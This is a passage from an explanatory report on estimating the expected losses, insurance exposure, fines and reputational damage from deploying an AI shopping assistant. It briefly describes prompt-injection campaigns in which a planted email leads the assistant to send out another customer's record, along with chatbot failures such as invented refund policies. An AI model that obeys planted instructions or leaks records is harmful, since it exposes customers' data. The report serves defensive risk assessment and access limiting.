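Limiting the records cuts the expected loss by 97%, even though it doesn't stop any attacks. An AIVSS score can't reflect a reduction that large because even the strongest safeguards lower it by only a third. OWASP calls that limit provisional and plans to revise it as firms report how well their safeguards work.

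The $2,000 estimate assumes the attacker gets only one record. An attacker who repeats the trick in 1,000 sessions can take 1,000 records, which raises the cost back towards the original figure. The retailer would also need an alarm for unusual numbers of record requests. As with refunds, software has to enforce the limit.

The same formula applies to leaks without an attacker, with conversations in place of campaigns. At one leak per million conversations, the assistant would leak a record 0.6 times a year on average. At $20,000 per leak, that would add $12,000 a year to the expected cost.

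### How uncertain the $60,000 is

The retailer has little idea how many people will attack its assistant. The expected loss would be $15,000 with five campaigns a year and $240,000 with 80. Replacing a model that fails in 2.4% of campaigns with one that fails in 2.0% would only reduce the expected loss from $72,000 to $60,000. The retailer would need thousands of tests to confirm such a small difference, and the number of attackers would still be the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Large differences between models do matter, such as the tenfold gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the July benchmark.

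The other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident in each of these ranges:

| Input | Low end | High end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns a year | 5 | 80 |
| Campaigns that succeed | 1% | 4% |
| Successes that reach customer records | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average cost per event | $150,000 | $2.4 million |

Multiplying all the low ends gives an expected loss of about $940 a year, and multiplying all the high ends gives $3.84 million. Both results are very unlikely, because they require every guess to be wrong in the same direction.

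FAIR analysts usually run a simulation instead. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the four values and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, which makes doubling as likely as halving, 90% of the results will fall between about $6,700 and $540,000. The middle result is $60,000, but the average is about $146,000, because the high results are much further from the middle than the low ones. A firm that multiplies its best guesses can therefore underestimate its average loss by more than half.

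The simulation can't correct for bad ranges. If the true number of campaigns is 500, the result will be wrong however many times the computer repeats the calculation. The simulation is mainly useful for showing which inputs are most worth learning more about. For the retailer, these are the number of campaigns and the cost per event, because the high end of each range is 16 times the low end.

### What a breach costs

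The best-known figures come from an annual study that IBM sponsors and analyses, and for which the Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts the interviews. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that the most expensive attacks on AI models and applications were prompt injection, at an average of $5.89 million, and model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct sensitive training data from a model's answers, at $6.07 million.

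Insurance claims suggest the typical loss is far smaller. Verizon and CyberAcuView, an organisation founded by large insurers, analysed 38,181 American claims with recorded losses from incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Half of the losses were above $83,000, a tenth above $920,000, and one in 40 above $5 million.

IBM's average is 60 times Verizon's median. Much of the gap comes from comparing an average with a median, since a few very large losses raise the average without changing the median. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, cites an earlier example from Sasha Romanosky, who examined more than 12,000 incidents in 2016 and found an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000.

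Verizon prefers medians because they describe a typical breach better, and it deliberately withholds its average. But calculating the expected annual loss requires an average, because rare disasters account for much of the money. Verizon's thresholds give a minimum for that average. If the lower half of the claims had cost nothing, and every other claim had only just passed the highest threshold it reached, the average would be 0.4 × $83,000 + 0.075 × $920,000 + 0.025 × $5 million, or about $227,000. Verizon says the true average has seven figures, which means at least $1 million.

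The estimate depends heavily on which loss figure is used. With 0.1 events a year, the retailer's expected loss would be $8,300 using Verizon's median and $589,000 using IBM's average for prompt injection. A figure based on the retailer's own size and data would be better than either. Verizon found a median loss of about $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those with revenue above $250 million.

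IBM's sample has serious limitations. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains that the researchers did not choose organisations by scientific sampling, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. They didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part had different costs. They also excluded breaches of fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records, and extrapolated some costs, including the value of lost customers. If the 2026 edition used the same methods, the $5.89 million figure for prompt injection is especially weak evidence, because it comes from only some of the AI-related breaches in the sample.

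Verizon's figures include the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, but leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation, so Verizon treats each loss as a minimum. But the study also excludes claims where the insurer paid nothing, often because the loss was smaller than the deductible, and this raises the median. The claims cover all kinds of cyber incidents, and few probably involve a hijacked AI assistant.

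The retailer can build its own figure from the work that a theft would create. For 30,000 stolen records, it might assume:

| Cost | Assumed amount |
| --- | --- |
| Finding out what happened | $150,000 |
| Notifying customers, at $2 each | $60,000 |
| Extra support staff and credit monitoring | $90,000 |
| Legal advice | $150,000 |
| Repairs and lost sales while the assistant is offline | $150,000 |
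| Total | $600,000 |

The theft of a single record would still cost the retailer $20,000, because it would have to pay for some investigation and legal advice however few customers were affected. The total leaves out fines and any loss of customers. IBM's average includes both, so a firm that adds a separate reputational loss to IBM's figure will count part of that loss twice.

The coding agent needs a separate estimate, because an attacker who compromises it may be able to put malicious code into the live shop. Verizon's closest category is software supply-chain incidents, in which malware or a serious bug in critical software affects the firms that depend on it. These made up only 2% of claims, but the median loss was $252,666 and the top 2.5% were above $100 million. The largest figures are capped at the most the policies would pay, so the victims lost more. Because losses vary so widely,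 the retailer should estimate the worst case as well as the average.

### How often attacks happen

More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach of their AI models or applications. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so this figure is closer to the share of breaches that involved AI than to the chance that an ordinary firm will have an AI breach. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes it as 21% of all breaches, up from 13% the year before.

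The same problem affects IBM's finding that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence that missing controls cause breaches than it seems, because only 40% of all the organisations in the study reported using such controls. If both figures measure the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI-related breach lacked the controls too. The difference still suggests that the controls help, although firms that have them may be more careful in other ways.

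The most common causes on IBM's list were compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). A model that better resists prompt injection would prevent neither, so the retailer's estimate needs a separate line for them.

Verizon's annual breach report has a similar limitation. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw and that 48% involved a third party. These percentages describe how breaches happened, not how likely a firm is to have one. Verizon calls the data a sample of convenience, meaning they come from whichever organisations supplied them. The data also date from 2025, before the latest models.

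Surveys can count incidents that never reach a public database. In a November 2026 survey by BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, 47% of security leaders said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool. Of these incidents, 77% involved tools the company had approved (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*), which supports checking approved tools as carefully as unapproved ones. The incidents should not all be counted as thefts, because an employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot has exposed it even if no thief sees it. Fewer than half of the respondents could produce any record of what kinds of data had left through AI tools, which suggests that some of their answers were guesses.

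To turn the 47% into an annual rate, the retailer would need to know what period the respondents had in mind. If incidents occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, 47% of organisations will have at least one when the average is 0.63 incidents per organisation, since 1 − e^(−0.63) is 0.47. That average works out to 0.63 incidents a year if all the respondents were describing the past year, or 0.21 if they were describing the past three.

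The retailer's own logs are probably the best source for the number of campaigns. Suppose it searches three months of email and chats for planted instructions and finds four separate campaigns. That suggests 16 a year, but a count of four is so small that the 95% interval runs from about four to 41 a year. A full year of logs would narrow the interval, but would still include only the attacks that someone could recognise. The number may also change quickly if criminals discover that the assistant is easy to exploit, so the retailer should update the estimate when it sees a new kind of attack.

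### Provider contracts and insurance

The $600,000 is the cost before the retailer recovers anything from other companies. It may not recover much under its contract with the model's provider. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays $120,000 a year, such a cap would leave it with at least $480,000 of the loss. It would also have to show that the provider broke the contract, which would be hard if the thief succeeded because the retailer had given its assistant access to every customer's record.

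Insurance coverage is also becoming less certain. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains what each one removes from a general liability policy, the ordinary policy that covers businesses against claims by outsiders.

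| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

None of these forms changes a cyber policy, which is the policy most likely to cover stolen customer records. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could traditionally cover data breaches involving AI. But "personal and advertising injury" usually includes some violations of privacy, and Jones Day (2026) lists general liability policies among those that may cover privacy and data risks from biometric technology. A retailer with either of the first two exclusions might therefore lose a second source of cover, which it would need if its cyber policy paid too little.

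The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it removes cover for any use or development of AI, and for failing to identify AI-generated content from someone else. A firm whose policy has this exclusion could have trouble claiming for bad advice from its chatbot as well as for a security failure.

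*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes commercial insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions, but in July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading court case had settled how to interpret the exclusions.

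The retailer can include this doubt in its estimate. Suppose its cyber policy would pay everything above a $100,000 deductible, but there is a 30% chance that the insurer could validly refuse a claim involving the assistant. The retailer's average share of each event would be 0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $600,000 = $250,000. With 0.1 events a year, its expected annual loss would be $25,000, plus the premium. If the insurer confirmed in writing that the policy covers the assistant, that loss would fall to $10,000. The policy may also have a lower cap for particular costs, such as lost sales during an outage.

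Specialist AI insurance is another option, but the retailer might not qualify. Testudo, a new company selling insurance through the Lloyd's market, planned to cover accidental disclosure of protected information. Independent Agent reports that Testudo expected to sell to firms that use another company's AI for customer service, but not to developers that customise models to create a specific application. The retailer fits the first description, but an insurer might argue that it also fits the second because it built its assistant around a rented model.

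### Fines

If the retailer has customers in the EU, a theft of their records could also lead to a fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The maximum fine for breaching the duty to secure personal data is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaking the law's basic principles, which include keeping data confidential.

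The EU's AI Act sets separate fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties. A shop's customer-service assistant is not normally a banned or high-risk use, so a data theft would expose the retailer mainly to liability under the GDPR. The AI Act rule most likely to affect the assistant is that people must know they are dealing with an AI system, and the retailer could break that rule without a security failure.

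In all four cases, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum only for firms with turnover above €500 million. A retailer with €100 million in turnover would therefore face the fixed maximums, and €20 million would be a fifth of its annual sales. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and using it as the expected fine would leave every other number in the estimate with little effect on the total.

A better method is to multiply the chance of a fine by its likely size. Baker Donelson, summarising IBM's study, reports that more than one in five organisations paid a regulatory fine after incidents involving AI tools that staff had used without approval. If the retailer assumes a 20% chance of a $300,000 fine, the expected cost of each event rises by $60,000 and the expected annual loss by $6,000. The size of the fine is a guess, and so is the chance, since thefts from an official assistant may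 not lead to fines at the same rate as incidents involving unapproved tools. Insurance may not cover the fine, because some countries don't allow insurers to pay regulatory penalties.

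## Estimating the damage to reputation

The retailer's assumed loss of $600,000 from a theft of customer records doesn't include the profit lost when customers read about the theft and shop elsewhere. That lost profit is a reputational loss, meaning money a firm loses because customers, staff, investors or regulators change their behaviour after a failure. People laughed at DPD's swearing chatbot, but this cost DPD money only if some of them then sent fewer parcels with the company.

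A 2018 study that Maréchal and colleagues summarise found that banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales after ordinary data breaches. A 2021 study found lower credit ratings or slower sales growth after such breaches.

### Counting each loss once

Direct costs and reputational losses often arise from the same people, so the retailer should decide in advance where each one belongs.

| Audience | Count as reputational loss | Leave out, to avoid counting it twice |
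| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Profit on purchases they no longer make | Refunds, and sales lost while the assistant is offline |
| Staff | The cost of replacing people who leave because of the failure | Overtime during the repairs |
| Investors and lenders | Higher interest on new loans | The fall in the share price |
| Regulators | Time spent on extra inspections | Fines and legal advice |

This estimate leaves out the fall in the share price, because adding it to the retailer's own estimate of lost customers would count the same customers twice. A share price reflects what investors expect the firm to earn in future, so if they expect the retailer to lose customers and pay a fine, the price falls by their estimate of both. Share prices are still a useful check on the total, because they are public and change within minutes of the news.

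### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around some news with the return it would probably have had without the news. The usual model is:

expected return = α + β × market return

α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

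Suppose a newspaper reports that the retailer's assistant has been misleading customers. The retailer's shares are worth $80 million in total, α is 0 and β is 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day before | +0.50% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Day of the report | −1.00% | −1.2% | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| Day after | +0.25% | +0.3% | +0.5% | +0.2% |
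| Sum | | −0.3% | −0.8% | −0.5% |

The sum of the abnormal returns, −0.5%, is the cumulative abnormal return. It amounts to $400,000 of the retailer's value.

However, share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the newspaper report. If the daily abnormal return has a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5%, the spread over three independent days is 1.5% × √3, or 2.6%. The shares would lose 0.5% or more in about 42% of three-day windows even without the report. A single fall would have to be about 5%, or $4 million, to stand out from this noise. The retailer therefore can't use its own share price to work out what the report cost it.

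Averaging over many firms helps because their random movements partly cancel out. Over 120 independent events, the spread of the average is 2.6% ÷ √120, or 0.24%. An average fall of 0.5% is about 2.1 times that, and chance alone would produce an average at least that far from zero less than 4% of the time.

This result is fragile. Firms that suffer similar failures tend to be in similar industries, so their shares often move together. If any two firms' abnormal returns had a correlation of just 0.02, the spread of the average would be 0.24% × √(1 + 119 × 0.02), or 0.44%, and we could no longer distinguish a 0.5% fall from chance. News also makes prices more volatile. If the daily spread rose to 2.5% around each event, the spread of the average would be 0.40% even with independent events.

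The benchmark can cause errors too. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes how AI news about one company can move the index that the event study uses for comparison. If the retailer's failure led investors to sell shares in all online shops, an index of online shops would fall, and part of the retailer's loss would be counted as a market-wide fall.

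### Share prices after failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they lowered share prices on average. Small firms lost a larger share of their value than large ones, which makes sense because a $1 million loss is 1.25% of the value of an $80 million retailer but a negligible fraction of Alphabet's. More recent failures also did more damage than older ones.

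They ranked failures of accuracy as the most damaging, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. That order is less certain than the overall effect. If each type had 30 events with the spread above, the averages for two types would have to differ by about 1.3 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger figure, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% for five American financial firms after AI incidents. Ordinary noise can't explain this, because it would give an average for five firms a spread of only about 1.2%. But a very large loss at one firm could. If one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would be −21%, although no firm lost close to that amount. The standard 95% interval for this hypothetical example would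 run from a fall of 65% to a rise of 23%.

The sample is also too small to separate the effects of the AI incidents from those of other events at the five firms. Durongkadej and colleagues found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have contributed to those problems or happened at firms already in trouble. The 21% figure is therefore not a usable estimate for the retailer. The effect on the rest of the financial industry was −0.13% over three days, which suggests that investors mostly treated the incidents as specific to those firms.

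Research on cyber incidents is older and larger. Maréchal and colleagues studied incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), used a three-day window and share prices from 119 firms. The fall was significant well below the 1% level by the usual test, but not after the researchers corrected for correlation between firms and for the extra volatility that news brings. This casts doubt on earlier studies that skipped these corrections.

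Cyber incidents may still do harm even though this result isn't significant. The best estimate for this sample is −0.89%, but zero is also compatible with the data. Losses were larger for data breaches, at 1.3% on average, and for firms in the health sector, at 5.2%. However, the researchers tested for effects by type of incident, industry, year, firm characteristics and news source, and that many tests will probably produce a few significant results by chance. The finding on data breaches is more credible than the rest because it matches a 2003 study by Campbell and colleagues, in which share prices fell significantly only when an attacker had gained access to confidential data.

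The average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion, or 1.3% of the firm's value, so the firms were worth very roughly $146 billion each, far larger than the $80 million retailer. If small firms also lose a larger share of their value from cyber incidents, as Song and colleagues found for AI failures, 1.3% is too low for the retailer.

A three-day window may also miss the effect of customers who leave slowly. The 2018 study of deposits and sales found that shares were still down 3.5% relative to the benchmark a year after a breach. But a longer window includes more unrelated price movement. With a daily spread of 1.5%, the spread over a year of 250 trading days is about 24%, so detecting a 3.5% loss requires a large sample.

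Publicity probably matters as well. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026), an event study of 44,859 news items about corporate misconduct, found that market losses reached $89.78 million and that investors reacted more strongly when the news was severe, financially important or in an influential outlet.

### Risks that investors already expected

Share prices react less to AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk, according to a 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Perhaps investors had allowed for the risk when they bought the shares. But the firms that disclose AI risks tend to be large. In Allmendinger and colleagues' own data, eight companies account for 87% of the incidents whose risk the company had disclosed. Since large firms' shares fall less after AI failures anyway, the weaker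 reaction might have little to do with disclosure. A fair test would compare incidents of similar severity at firms of similar size.

There is some evidence that investors price AI risks before a company has an AI incident. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American companies outside the technology industry around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, grouping them by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the best-rated fifth. The difference was greatest among firms with high exposure to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

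That comparison covered only one event, so anything else that hurt badly rated firms in those two weeks could have produced the same pattern. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore repeated the test for November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, and badly rated firms again did worse.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, reached a different result on privacy. Using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles, Shen tested whether shares that are sensitive to news about a particular AI risk earn higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for that risk. Returns were reliably higher only for misinformation, not for privacy and security. Even the misinformation result mostly reflects news about policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so it doesn't measure what a company loses when its chatbot gives false information.

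The two papers measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Ceccarelli and Wang compared how well firms manage their own risks, while Shen looked for risks that affect many firms at once. Shen points out that investors needn't demand compensation for harm confined to one company, because they can spread their money across many. The retailer can't do that, so a theft that an investor with shares in 100 companies would barely notice could still cost the retailer a year's profit.

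### Whom customers blame

In eight experiments, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (*When Algorithms Fail*, 2021) found that consumers were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. They suggest that people hold an algorithm less responsible because they see it as less able to form intentions.

In a preliminary experiment, 403 people read about an investment company. Some read that an error had cost its clients money, and the rest read only that the company reduced its clients' risks. The table shows their average ratings of the company.

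| | No error | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company relies on an algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| Company relies on people | 5.31 | 3.63 |

The error lowered the company's rating by 1.00 when the algorithm made it and by 1.68 when a manager did.

Two other experiments measured what people did. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi told 157 people about an electronics shop that had used an offensive headline in a charity campaign, then let them donate up to 150 cents through the shop. People gave an average of 20.7 cents if they had read that an algorithm designed the advertisement, and 7.8 cents if they had read that managers designed it. In the other experiment, people offered a website an average of 3.2 items of free advice after an algorithm's mistake, compared with 2.5 after an employee's.

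These sums are tiny, and the participants weren't customers who had lost anything. Many of them also held people responsible for the algorithm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far a human at the electronics shop had caused the error. Those who had read about an algorithm still gave an average of 5.8, compared with 6.3 for the others.

Consumers were less forgiving if the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a task that required subjective judgement, or interacted with the customer. The retailer's assistant uses machine learning and talks to customers. If the retailer gives it a human name and lets it judge whether a worn coat deserves a refund, the assistant will meet all four conditions. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's warning that a company takes a risk by giving a program a name and a personality.

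A chatbot's human manner may also have advantages. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a research review, reports that fewer customers switch to a human agent after a service failure if the chatbot looks and communicates like a person. Both findings can be true, since a customer may be patient with a friendly chatbot during a minor problem and still blame the company for a serious one.

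Other studies, cited in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, found that people expected AI to be perfect and forgave human errors more readily. Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Studies of "algorithm aversion" test whether people will keep using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, whereas Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi asked what people thought of the company. A customer who gets a wrong answer may refuse to use the assistant again but keep buying from the retailer. The retailer would then pay for more telephone calls but lose no sales.

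*The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the experiments closest to the retailer's situation. First 236 people, and then another 364, used a shopping chatbot with scripted answers. People who received more false product information rated the service lower. In some groups a human agent then stepped in, which eased people's frustration at not getting a useful answer but didn't significantly reduce their discomfort at finding that a source they had trusted was wrong. The experiments didn't include a human making the same mistakes, so they can't show whether customers blame machines less than people. They also didn't measure purchases, so they can't show how many customers would leave.

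A retailer can measure how much repeat business it loses when its AI assistant gives customers wrong answers about refunds. Suppose it compares 2,000 customers who got a wrong answer with 2,000 who asked similar questions and got a correct one. If 36% of the first group and 40% of the second buy again within six months, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7. Comparing the first group with all other customers would be misleading, because people who ask about refunds are often unhappy already. The test doesn't cover people who only read about the failure, and they may react differently.

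### What companies tell investors

In an analysis published by the National Law Review, 38% of S&P 500 firms cited reputational risk from AI, more than cited any other AI risk. American listed companies must describe their most significant risks in annual filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that a false or incomplete filing can lead to enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. A firm might therefore hope to learn from these filings which failures happen and what they cost.

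Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to see how well the filings match events. AI models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

| Did the company's filings name the incident's type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
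| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

A general sentence about inaccurate AI output counts as covering every incident of that type, so the 50% coverage is an upper limit on how much the filings reveal. But the figure also includes years when few companies mentioned AI at all. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

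Companies that only deploy AI systems, like the retailer, have some of the least informative filings. Their filings had named the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, traced 307 incidents through the filings of 21 companies over the following year and found that the companies had specifically described only four (1.3%). Including related legal consequences raised the total to seven. The disclosed incidents tended to involve large costs or formal legal proceedings, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Both studies drew on the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent, but they reached similar conclusions by different methods.

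An incident can cost a company money even if the company never discloses it. The law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and Alphabet could lose $10 million without it mattering to investors. The few incidents that do appear in company filings are among the most expensive, so a firm that averaged their costs would get an estimate that is far too high.

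Allmendinger and colleagues mainly criticize the filings for recording risks to the company and leaving out harm to other people. They contrast two incidents from November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already disclosed in its filings. Changes to Google's search also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income, but Alphabet didn't name that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards. Even when companies disclose the risk of a system failure, they often mention only the harm to themselves.

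Allmendinger and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and they argue that publicity is what gives companies a reason to improve. This is their answer to the objection that these filings exist to protect investors and that other laws should protect everyone else. They would either require companies to disclose harm to others or have authorities impose fines large enough to matter to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes the smaller change of bringing AI incidents into the SEC's existing reporting system, as the SEC's 2023 rule did for cyberattacks.

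An estimate of reputational loss that counts only the firm's money will assign a low value to a failure that badly hurts people who can't sue or take their business elsewhere. If the assistant reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the retailer may lose only that customer's business. The retailer should record this kind of harm separately, in words, rather than represent it with a small dollar figure.

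A listed firm can also mislead investors if its filings say a failure "could" happen when it already has. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data this way.

### Scenarios for the retailer

The retailer can list a few specific failures, work out who would hear about each one, and estimate how many of those people would act differently. The evidence above doesn't show what percentage of its revenue the retailer would lose.

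Suppose the retailer has 500,000 customers and makes a profit of $60 a year on each, before overheads. It assumes that a customer who leaves would otherwise have stayed two more years, so each departure costs it $120. The retailer counts lost profit rather than lost revenue because it doesn't have to buy the coats it no longer sells.

The first scenario is the theft of 30,000 customer records. The retailer assumes that between 2% and 15% of the affected customers would leave, or 600 to 4,500 people. Of the other 470,000 customers, up to 1% might leave after reading the news, or as many as 4,700 people. Losing these customers would cost between $72,000 and about $1.1 million.

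The retailer assumes that up to eight developers would resign and that each would cost $40,000 to replace. It also assumes that lenders would charge up to half a percentage point of extra interest on a new $20 million loan for two years. The table compares this theft with two other failures, and all the figures are assumptions.

| Scenario | Customers | Staff | Lenders | Regulators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
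| A thief takes 30,000 records | $72,000 to $1.1 million | $0 to $320,000 | $0 to $200,000 | $0 to $150,000 |
| An abusive reply to one customer spreads online | $0 to $300,000 | $0 to $40,000 | $0 | $0 to $10,000 |
| The assistant tells 500 customers about a refund policy that doesn't exist | $3,000 to $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 to $50,000 |

In the third row, even if half of the 500 customers left, the retailer would lose only $30,000 in profit. The second failure harms one person but could cost ten times as much if 0.5% of all customers left. The false refund policy could become just as expensive if a newspaper reported it, as happened to Air Canada over a claim worth C$812. The retailer should therefore estimate how likely each failure is to become public separately from how likely it is to happen.

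The losses in the first row add up to between $72,000 and about $1.8 million. The retailer should take the top of that range seriously, because the same headlines would reach customers, developers and lenders, so all the losses could plausibly be high together. At 0.1 thefts a year, the reputational loss would add between $7,000 and $177,000 a year to the $60,000 in direct costs.

The research on share prices allows a rough check. If the retailer lost 1.3% of its $80 million value, as the average firm does after a data breach, it would lose $1.04 million. Subtracting the $600,000 in direct costs leaves $440,000 for lost customers, fines and everything else. That is within the range, but the 1.3% comes from much larger companies and could easily be wrong for this one.

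Some firms combine all this into a single reputation score, such as 7 out of 10. The retailer couldn't compare that score with the price of a safeguard or use it to tell whether customers or lenders were the problem, and no later event could prove it wrong. An estimated range for the number of customers who would leave is also largely guesswork at first, but the retailer can replace it after a real failure. Six months later, it can count how many affected customers have stopped buying and compare them with similar unaffected customers.

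## Deciding whether to deploy, and responding when something goes wrong

The retailer can use its test results and loss estimates to decide whether to deploy its assistant as built, deploy it with narrower access, delay it, or decline to use it. If each conversation the assistant handles saves $2 in staff time after the cost of the model, 50,000 conversations a month would save $1.2 million a year. Limiting each session to one customer's record costs $40,000 a year, mostly for staff to handle the requests that the assistant no longer can. The table compares the choices over the first year, counting only thefts of customer records as losses.

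| Choice | Saving | Cost of the limit | Expected theft loss | Net benefit | Cost if five thefts occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy as built | $1,200,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $1,140,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Deploy with one record per session | $1,200,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $1,158,000 | $100,000 |
| Wait three months, then deploy with the limit | $900,000 | $30,000 | $1,500 | $868,500 | $100,000 |
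| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On average, the narrower version is only $18,000 better than the original. The last column gives a stronger reason to choose it, because the retailer could survive losing $100,000 in a bad year but might not survive losing $3 million. A two-week delay to finish testing costs about $46,000, but waiting three months costs about $290,000, so the retailer needs a good reason to wait that long.

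### Evidence that should change the decision

One bad test result can be enough to narrow the assistant's access. If a planted email makes the assistant send out another customer's record even once, a thief could do the same, so the retailer can block access to that record without knowing exactly how often the attack works. Widening access takes far more evidence, since 300 independent tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. The retailer should run those tests on a copy of the system that already has the wider access, because an attack that failed for lack of access may succeed there.

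Delay makes sense when the retailer expects to fix or learn something specific. A broken permission rule is a good reason to delay, because developers can repair it and repeat the probes within days. The prospect of a better model is a weak reason unless the retailer has decided what test result the new model must achieve. Otherwise it could wait indefinitely, at a cost of $100,000 a month.

The retailer should decline a use if no limit it can afford would make the remaining harm acceptable. Reading out customers' addresses over chat may be such a use, because a violent former partner could use it to find a customer. The retailer can refuse that one function and still deploy the rest. It should also decline to have the coding agent write a report if a developer would need as long to check the report as to write it.

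Whoever would answer for a loss should sign the decision to deploy. The head of customer service benefits from the savings, so she shouldn't sign alone. A security manager should sign a statement of what the tests covered and what they left out, and a senior executive should accept the remaining risk. At a firm worth $80 million, the board should make any decision that could cost $3 million in one year. The signed document should record the model version, the three-column list, the test results and the conditions for switching the assistant off. The approval should expire after six months so that somebody has to look at the evidence again.

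### Access no wider than the user's

The assistant should be able to open only what the customer it is serving could open. A password for the whole database gives it too much access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, and advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. The retailer's software can take the customer's identity from her login and add it to every query, so the model can't retrieve anyone else's orders. Email needs an extra step because senders can forge their addresses, so the assistant can reply with a link to a login page.

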